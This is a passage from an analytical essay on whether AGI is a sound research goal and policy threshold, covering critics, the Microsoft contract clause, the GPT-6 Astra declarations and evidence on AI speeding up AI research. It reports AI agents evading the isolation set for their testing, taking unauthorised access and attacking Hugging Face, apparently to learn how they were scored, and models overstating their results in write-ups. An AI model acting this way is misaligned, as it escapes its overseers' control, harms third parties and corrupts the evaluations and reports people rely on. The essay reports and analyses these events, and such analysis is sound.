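The remaining claim is that the goal of AGI worsens problems the field already had. This seems plausible, especially where publicity is involved, but the paper supports it only with examples and citations. A stronger test would compare studies framed around AGI with similar studies that never mention it, and count how often the researchers in each group state in advance what result would prove them wrong. Mathematical results from 2026 also suggest that a vague overall goal need not make the work under it vague. OpenAI pursues AGI, and its models settled the unit distance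 problem and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, both of which mathematicians had stated precisely long before.

### Replacing the goal or repairing it

The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should be highly specific about their scientific, engineering and social goals, because otherwise developers can exploit the gap between what the public thinks a system achieves and what it does. The field should have many goals and many routes to them, and could spread its computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results, and the workers who label training data. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a crisis such as climate change may call for a unifying goal.

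They also take seriously the possibility that AGI needs only a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating the disagreements that other definitions run together, and concede that they "cannot rule out" a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They give three reasons for preferring to drop it anyway:

- People often want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, and that conflicts with having many specific goals.
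- The word has a cultural weight that no definition will remove. People project utopias and catastrophes onto it, then use them to ask for power and resources.
- If the field must have an overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

The point about cultural weight is the most persuasive, because a careful definition in a technical paper does little to change what readers take from a headline. But it is an objection to the word more than to the aim. The conflict with pluralism arises only if AGI is *the* goal, since a pluralist would presumably have to tolerate a few laboratories pursuing it among many that don't.

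Benefit to human beings looks like a weak replacement for AGI as a research goal. It is at least as contested as AGI, and OpenAI could adopt it today without changing its mission. The paper answers that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers, and democratic ways to argue about the common good. These help with a particular product but give much less guidance to someone deciding what a whole field should work on.

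### A procedure for judging definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones tried a different kind of repair, a framework called DAF-AGI that judges definitions of AGI without adding another. He demonstrated it by testing the claim that AGI has already arrived. An assessor rates a definition as high, partial or low on five questions. Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed? Does passing require breadth that the claimant can't reduce afterwards? Does the definition say whether the system must act autonomously? Does it say exactly what standard or which people the system must match? Would a result still mean the same thing some years later?

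| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at tasks the claimant chooses | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
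| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of the definitions rates high on stability. Chollet's puzzles fall short because their second version was much harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

The assessor then carries out an unscored audit, which records who wrote the definition, who gains if a system passes, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones accepts that an author with a stake in the result can still write a good definition, but he worries about using it as a public standard, as one might worry about a safety standard written by the company it regulates. He has in mind countries that adopt definitions made elsewhere. The nineteen countries in a Latin American index of AI receive about 1.12 percent of global investment in AI while producing some 6.6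 percent of the world's output, and he wants them to be able to contest, certify and revise the definitions they use. This would partly address both exclusion and the illusion of consensus.

One objection is that the framework embeds values too. Aguilera Briones starts from the premise that no definition of intelligence is free of interests, then offers criteria that he picked himself. He replies that DAF-AGI never declares a system to be AGI, so no company's value depends on its verdict. He also asks that a framework be open to inspection and revision, as his is, rather than neutral. He adds that if embedding values were enough to defeat a framework, it would also defeat all public standards and the objection itself. He grants that part of the objection stands, because he designed the criteria for settling disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Somebody who wanted an early warning of danger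 would accept false alarms that someone settling those disputes could not.

These replies deal with the charge of self-contradiction, but they aren't evidence that the procedure works. Nobody has yet tested whether two independent assessors would give the same ratings. Even if they did, DAF-AGI addresses a different question from the ICML paper, because people could use a definition to tell precisely when AGI had arrived even if it described something not worth building.

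### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, objects to the word "general". He thinks no intelligence is general, including human intelligence, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

In December 2025 LeCun backed this up with some counting, during an online argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose that each one is either on or off, and that a visual task is any rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. With $n$ fibres there are $2^n$ patterns and therefore $2^{2^n}$ rules, so two fibres already allow 16. For a million fibres, compare the number of possible rules with the number that a brain could carry out:

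$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} \quad \text{against at most} \quad 2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$$

The second figure assumes a brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each described by 32 bits. It is enormous but a negligible fraction of the first.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and today's AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that humans invented chess and airliners without having evolved for either.

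Hassabis seems to have the stronger argument. Almost all the rules in LeCun's count have no pattern, so stating one would take an astronomically long list of answers, and nobody would want the task done. The Legg-Hutter formula gives such tasks almost no weight. The main definitions of AGI also don't require universality, which Goertzel ruled out for any real system when he adopted the term.

LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary. A person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation in theory, but would be extremely inefficient at most of them. The term "AGI" is still open to fair criticism, because "human-level" and "general" are different things, and a laboratory that aims for one shouldn't claim to be pursuing the other. LeCun accepts that very capable machines are possible, and would rather aim for ones that learn new tasks quickly.

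### Where the goal came from and whom it serves

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, including the ambition to produce superior beings, and that their promise of utopia serves to excuse harm to people now. They want engineers to build well-defined systems for specific purposes instead.

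Others dispute this history, and the record is mixed. Goertzel is a transhumanist who wrote a "cosmist manifesto", and his fellow organiser Bruce Klein cared most about human immortality. But McCarthy's Dartmouth project predates most of these movements, and Gubrud coined the phrase in a warning about war. Defenders of the movements also object that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal, including AGI. Yudkowsky, a central figure in rationalism, has spent years trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The ideological history may help explain why certain people took up AGI and why others funded them. But a goal with disreputable origins can still be a good one, so whether AGI is worth pursuing today has to be argued separately.

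The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna focus more on who profits now. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, and AGI as part of the same sales pitch. They argue that talk of thinking machines helps companies attract investment and makes it easier for employers to justify replacing workers, even when the replacement does the job worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a milder version of this argument when they describe people using AGI to support their calls for power and resources.

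Profiting from a claim does not make it false. Bender and Hanna also deny that language models think or understand, though it has become harder to dismiss what such models can do. But their point about financial interests doesn't depend on the technology being a sham, because it would matter even more who owned a machine if it could do most people's jobs.

### An argument from evolution

Most of these critics assume that general intelligence in a machine would be worth something. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown this, at least on the timescale of evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long without anything resembling general intelligence. When an asteroid wiped out about 76 percent of species 66 million years ago, small bodies, broad diets and burrowing habits helped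 animals to survive, and palaeontologists do not list brain size among the traits that mattered. Large brains may even be a liability for a species. They are associated with lower death rates in birds, but larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

Klotz then describes an "existential risk paradox". General intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that has led a species to threaten its own existence, for example through nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results. If so, alignment would not remove the danger, because an AGI that did exactly what people wanted could still change the world in ways it did not predict. Klotz concludes that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. If the system might be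 conscious, they would owe it the conditions for a good life, much as parents owe them to their children.

The biological evidence is weaker than it looks. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and single species rarely last long. A fairer comparison would use the primates, which have existed for tens of millions of years. Klotz admits that choosing lineages that are still alive introduces survivorship bias. Cyanobacteria, another of the paper's examples of success, may be a counterexample to the paradox, because they filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned much of the life at the time and may have helped cause a global ice age.

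How long a species survives has little to do with many of the reasons people want AGI, such as curing diseases. Klotz replies that the practical case for AGI is itself about survival, which is true of asteroid defence but not of most of what people want from AI. Another objection is that an intelligent species might prevent an extinction, which horseshoe crabs can't do. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection and answers that intelligence has so far created such risks faster than it has provided ways to control them. The evolutionary record is therefore weak evidence against AGI, but the argument that a well-aligned system could still be dangerous doesn't depend on it.

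### What AI researchers say they want

Critics of AGI often cite a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Asked which of two aims should come first, 77 percent of respondents chose AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23 percent chose "the direct pursuit of AGI". Academia was the main affiliation of 67 percent of respondents, and corporate research of 19 percent. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

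That figure may come from well under 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 percent those on AI with a physical body, and 36 percent those for the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If AGI attracted similar interest, between 150 and 260 people answered. Even with 150, sampling error would be only about seven percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt, but it is less clear whom these volunteers represent.

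The wording is a bigger problem. Hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and the two options are compatible. Shah and colleagues, who plan for AGI, would say they want both. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents either did not support halting AGI research until people could fully control the systems, or thought a halt unenforceable. So the 77 percent is evidence that researchers want limits on the risks taken to reach AGI, but not that they want the field to give up on it.

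Salvaggio also cites the 76 percent of survey respondents who thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI as a reason to doubt that AGI is close. But the question was whether that method would work, not when AGI would arrive, and respondents answered it before the advances of 2026.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey that asked a more open question. It received 4,260 responses in the summer of 2024, a response rate of about 7.6 percent. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, 10.6 percent of those who answered named malicious use, 5.1 percent named hype, and only 3 percent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about what people will do with it. That fits the ICML paper's call for specific social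 goals, although a researcher who worries most about malicious use may still hope for AGI.

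## The case that AGI is not a threshold policy can use

The vagueness of AGI is a bigger problem for a government that prepares laws and budgets for the day it arrives than for a researcher, who can work on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists then at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI will not arrive on a particular day. They accept that AI will keep improving and may eventually transform the economy, but they deny that a company's announcement of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses, regulators or safety researchers a reason to do anything differently.

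### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

People often compare the pursuit of AGI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI lacks the two properties that made the bomb a sensible milestone. Nobody could doubt whether a bomb test had worked, and the weapon changed the war and world politics almost at once.

They first ask whether anyone could tell when a system had become AGI. They sort definitions of AGI into those based on effects on the world, internal workings and test behaviour, and find a fault in each kind. They are most interested in the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a machine that outperformed people at most paid work would certainly matter. But no laboratory can test for that, since how well a system does a job depends partly on what society lets it do. However capable an AI is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody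 allows it to run large experiments on patients. Observers could confirm that a system met such a definition only after AI had spread through the economy, which is too late for a warning. Definitions based on internal workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Benchmark scores are easy to observe, but developers can raise them without making a system more useful.

Their example is o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and run code as it reasoned, which some commentators called AGI. They imagine a far more skilled successor with the same design. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat anyone. It would arguably be AGI by several definitions, yet it would learn nothing lasting from its work and would probably fail at many real jobs. They suspect that people disagree about such systems because each person has different work in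 mind, and ability is much easier to turn into useful work in some fields than in others.

The next step in the argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, workplaces and institutions. Diffusion requires building useful products, training staff, reorganising companies and settling legal questions, which took decades with electricity and computers. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year, and it was remarkable because that growth lasted so long. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this view in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" means comparable with electricity or the internet, not unimportant. If they are right, a country gains little by building AGI a few months before its rivals, especially as knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. They want governments to worry less about that race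 and more about whether their own industries can use AI well.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which is what a system can do when set a task, from power, which is what its surroundings let it change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor count the first two as capability and the last two as power that people would have to hand over. So they don't think any level of capability makes loss of control inevitable. They expect businesses to have strong reasons of their own to supervise AI, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

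They are much less sure about the last step, which concerns recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because researchers would still have to collect data, pay for computing power and avoid crowding around the same popular ideas. But they say they could be wrong, and they want early-warning systems. They argue that a definition of AGI would not provide one, because AI could reach AGI while still far from improving itself, or begin improving itself before reaching AGI.

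AGI would be hard to define even if a sudden change were coming, because an event can be sudden and still hard to define in advance. The claims about diffusion and power are meant to show that no sudden change is coming, but they are forecasts, and evidence could count against them.

### When capability brings power

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they may be roughly right about the labour market of 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology rather than the technology itself. It also argues that the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI, because earlier inventions gave people better tools for acting on their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking. This is a fair warning about choosing comparisons, but it shows only that AI might be different.

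The critic also rejects separating intelligence from power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI could do the same or use other AIs. In their longer essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a version of this by comparing AI with people who use AI, instead of with people working alone. The critic offers chess as a counterexample. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for about two decades that a person and a computer together would beat a computer alone. The critic estimates that the person had stopped adding anything by around 2013.

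An incident in July 2026 is harder to dismiss. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes how about 1,200 of the company's agents found a way to communicate during testing, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They gained unauthorised internet access, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, running code on its servers and copying private files. Agents also obtained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. They got this power because they were good at breaking into computers, not because anyone had decided to give it to them.

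Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had safeguarded the tests poorly. The software that monitors its models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and staff who linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in June advised that there was no need to stop it. Better precautions might well have prevented the attack. But their argument assumes that people can withhold power from a system however capable it becomes, and some capabilities, most clearly skill at computer intrusion, are abilities to gain power. That is a reason for policymakers to watch intrusion skill closely, but it gives them little reason to watch for AGI, because an agent could be excellent at intrusion and poor at most of what the definitions of AGI require.

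### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, makes a broader criticism than Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AGI could arrive and not matter much. In *The Myth of AGI*, he argues that the idea of AGI is an illusion that distracts people from governing digital technology. He traces fears of AGI to three connected fallacies. The first is unlimited generality, the belief that a machine's intelligence could extend to everything. The second is anthropomorphism, which here means crediting machines with their own goals and a wish to survive. The third is the assumption that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

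Mueller concludes that governments should regulate particular uses of AI sector by sector. A medical regulator would deal with diagnostic software, for example, and a financial regulator with automated trading, without either needing to know whether AGI had been achieved.

The charge of unlimited generality does not apply to the main definitions, which require only human-level breadth. The charge of anthropomorphism is fair against stories in which a machine simply wants to live, but an AI can behave dangerously without a survival instinct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. An AI also would not need unlimited power to do serious harm.

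Regulation by sector works well for products, since a hospital and a bank face different risks from a wrong answer. But it doesn't cover a general-purpose model during development, because the model belongs to no sector until someone uses it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, took place during testing. Mueller's proposal would therefore probably also need some rules for developers, although those rules would not have to mention AGI either.

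### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to tell when AGI had been achieved, because Microsoft's commercial rights depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the arrangement originally meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

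| Date | Test for AGI | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| 2023, as The Information later reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end |
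| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The $100 billion figure made the definition less vague by measuring profit instead of intelligence. A company might earn that much from a popular product that nobody considered general. The test was still open to dispute, because it reportedly required systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, and people could argue about that long before any money came in.

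Under the October 2025 terms, a panel would check any declaration of AGI, but OpenAI (2025) did not publish the panel's criteria. The companies also began to replace the threshold with dates. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods depended on the panel's verdict but would end after 2030 in any case. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now covered models built after AGI.

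Six months later, OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. According to Android Authority, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and said it had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

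This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since two well-advised companies spent years trying to tie obligations to AGI and ended up tying them to dates and a sum of money. But it does not show that the task was impossible. The companies said they wanted simplicity and predictability, and the April agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so they may have dropped the clause as part of a wider bargain. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying it. If a regulator attached burdensome duties to AGI, developers would instead be eager to show that their systems fell just short.

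### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said at the briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote that AGI had arrived. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Huang had said the same twice before. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a test his September post did not mention.

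A week after the release, AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Its review compared Astra's results with proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game. One of the newer proposals, from Gary Marcus and former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, lists ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The review found that no test was generally accepted and that nobody had evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. The Navier-Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced within days of the declarations, came from a more capable internal model, so it could not count as Astra's achievement.

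Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with software designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, regards both scores as legitimate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model in the standard set-up can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and that this set-up compares companies' models on equal terms. The score with OpenAI's software shows how well Astra works with OpenAI's own tools.

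Astra's score also depended on the amount of reasoning. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5 percent in the standard set-up and 98.0 percent with OpenAI's software. If a law had set a threshold of 90 percent on this benchmark, lawyers could have accepted both results and still argued about whether the law covered Astra.

Even a score of 99.9 percent did not persuade the organisers that AGI had been achieved. They define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. But the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack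 evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. By 9 November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to the company's own definition of AGI, since it measures performance on economically valuable work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials included no GDPval score. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that such a score would settle much. She told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant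 marketing term".

Investors could first react on Tuesday 8 September, after a holiday weekend. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15 percent, while Nvidia's fell 2 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. If he is right, investors were responding to a good product, whether or not it was AGI.

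Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI. They reflect too many other things, including competition between AI companies, and the two leading laboratories were not publicly traded. He would look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and real rates would rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who believed in 10 percent growth would push them towards 10 percent. Real rates in September were far below that. They had climbed three to four points since 2021, but central banks were fighting inflation for much of that time. Investors could be wrong, but real rates track a consequence of AI that governments care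 about, and using them doesn't require a definition of AGI.

### What the declarations triggered

No law took effect because Brockman or Huang said that AGI had arrived. The US government had reviewed Astra before its release, but the review was voluntary and explicitly not a form of approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Neither the US review nor the Commission's power to evaluate models depended on whether Astra was AGI, and since April OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have not depended on that either.

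OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

To keep Delaware's attorney general from objecting to its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to use its charter's principles in carrying out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires OpenAI to publish the charter. But the principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The charter was still on the company's website in August.

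Brockman's announcement did not trigger the promise, which applies only when somebody else is ahead. But the promise may have applied in the months before. Luria said that OpenAI had not had the leading model for about a year. If Astra was AGI, whoever led during that year was presumably also close to AGI, and probably had a better-than-even chance of reaching it within two years. OpenAI kept competing. It could say that no rival was close enough, or that the leader was not sufficiently value-aligned, and the charter sets no test for either. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by the promise and explain how it has prepared to keep it.

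A much narrower threshold than AGI did have consequences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities in the versions it released. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became this capable, failed to do so, and had to improvise the safeguards. Still, the threshold gave the company a rough idea of what to look for and a reason to act when it found it.

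Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a declaration of AGI would be a non-event for policy, and the one made in September was. This supports their view less than it seems to, because governments and companies had attached hardly any consequences to AGI. Policy would have changed little even if the declaration had marked an important advance.

### How quickly AI is spreading

The forecast of slow diffusion has held up less well. To support it, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey misses companies that build AI into their own software, and probably many of the heaviest users.

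Spending has since grown faster than nearly anyone expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By his count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $96 billion in a single quarter, although customers spent much of that in the hope of future demand.

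Revenue on this scale is strong evidence against the idea that businesses have barely begun to adopt AI. But $100 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of world economic output, and a company can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reorganisation to take decades.

Employment figures should come closer to measuring real effects. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada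 also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

If AI has caused the American gap, it is already changing who gets a first job in some occupations only a few years after ChatGPT appeared, which is quick compared with the spread of electricity. But the three studies describe a gradual and uneven change, with no sign of the sudden mass unemployment that some people associate with AGI. They also give no reason to expect a jump when a model meets a particular definition of AGI.

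Software is the clearest exception to slow diffusion. Programmers can try a new model within hours of its release and check much of its work automatically. The critic cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. So AI may be spreading fastest inside the companies that build it, where speed matters most to the argument about recursive self-improvement.

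### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI believes that AI doing AI research will mainly determine the pace of progress within the next few years. It took a small step in that direction with Astra, the first model whose training it supervised with significant help from other models. The evidence from October and November 2026 is mixed, partly because the organisations involved measured different things.

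METR studied the tasks that make up research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It reports that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. This length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

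Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own overall progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two accounts leave very different impressions, though both could be true, since AI could contribute a great deal to progress that was no faster than before.

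For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent.

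These findings are consistent if AI has become very good at some parts of research while other parts still limit the overall pace. Suppose half the time on a project goes into writing code and the other half into choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would finish only twice as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of bottleneck in mind. It also means a modest overall speed-up could become a large one fairly quickly if AI became good at the remaining parts.

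One set of results may show the beginning of this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used figures that OpenAI published in November to calculate that the prediction errors of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. This is the strongest evidence here of faster progress in the models themselves, but it covers less than a year at one company and does not separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers.

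### Whether a definition would detect a sharp change

The evidence so far does not settle whether a sharp change is coming, but it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that change will take decades look less secure for AI research than for the rest of the economy. A sudden acceleration in AI research could matter before most workplaces noticed it, particularly if it produced abilities like those behind the July attack.

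AGI would be a poor way to detect when AI can take over AI research, even for someone who thinks that change is close. AI research is a tiny fraction of paid work, so AI could take it over long before it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that could not store new memories would fall short of AGI, although thousands of copies sharing written notes might still run a research laboratory. A system could also meet that definition without being able to do frontier AI research, because it would only have to match a well-educated adult in every domain, and most well-educated adults cannot do such research.

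Defenders of the concept can fairly answer that they never meant it to signal when to act. Shah and colleagues use a level of AGI to decide how capable a system their safeguards should withstand, which is sensible for planning and does not require anyone to recognise when that level is reached. But a legal duty has to begin at a point that a developer and a regulator can both identify.

More direct signs of recursive self-improvement are how much of the research still needs people, whether models can invent methods they have not seen, and whether progress is faster than the usual trends. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate self-improvement. None of these signs is easy to interpret, as Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress illustrate, and some of the most useful figures are public only because companies chose to release them. But the signs would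 at least relate to the change that people fear, which could be well under way while experts still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

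## Whether general capability brings moral competence

None of the leading definitions of AGI requires a system to behave well. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by the reward it earns, whatever the reward is for, so a swindler in an environment that rewards swindling can score as well as a doctor in one that rewards cures. None of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains is about morality. OpenAI's charter comes closest to including it, because it defines AGI by performance at work, and a nurse or a judge who treats people badly is bad at the job. But under that definition, only misconduct that an employer notices and minds would count against a system. A system could therefore count as AGI and still lie, cheat or hurt people. Critics conclude that the goal of AGI leaves out much of what anyone would want from a powerful machine.

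Being good at morality can mean knowing what most people would judge right, reasoning well about a hard case by noticing the details that matter and weighing them properly, or acting accordingly when there is a job to finish and nobody has mentioned ethics. A model, like a person, can have one of these abilities without the others. Most embezzlers, for example, know that embezzlement is wrong. Moral competence means acting on morally relevant considerations for the right reasons, which takes more than producing acceptable moral statements.

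### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to cure malaria or to make as many paperclips as possible. If the paperclip-making machine got better at planning, it would make more paperclips, but the improvement would not lead it to doubt that they were worth making.

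Some philosophers think that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them, and that nobody can fully grasp such a truth without being moved to act on it. This objection doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, because he defined intelligence narrowly. Even if full rationality includes caring about moral truths, a machine could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational.

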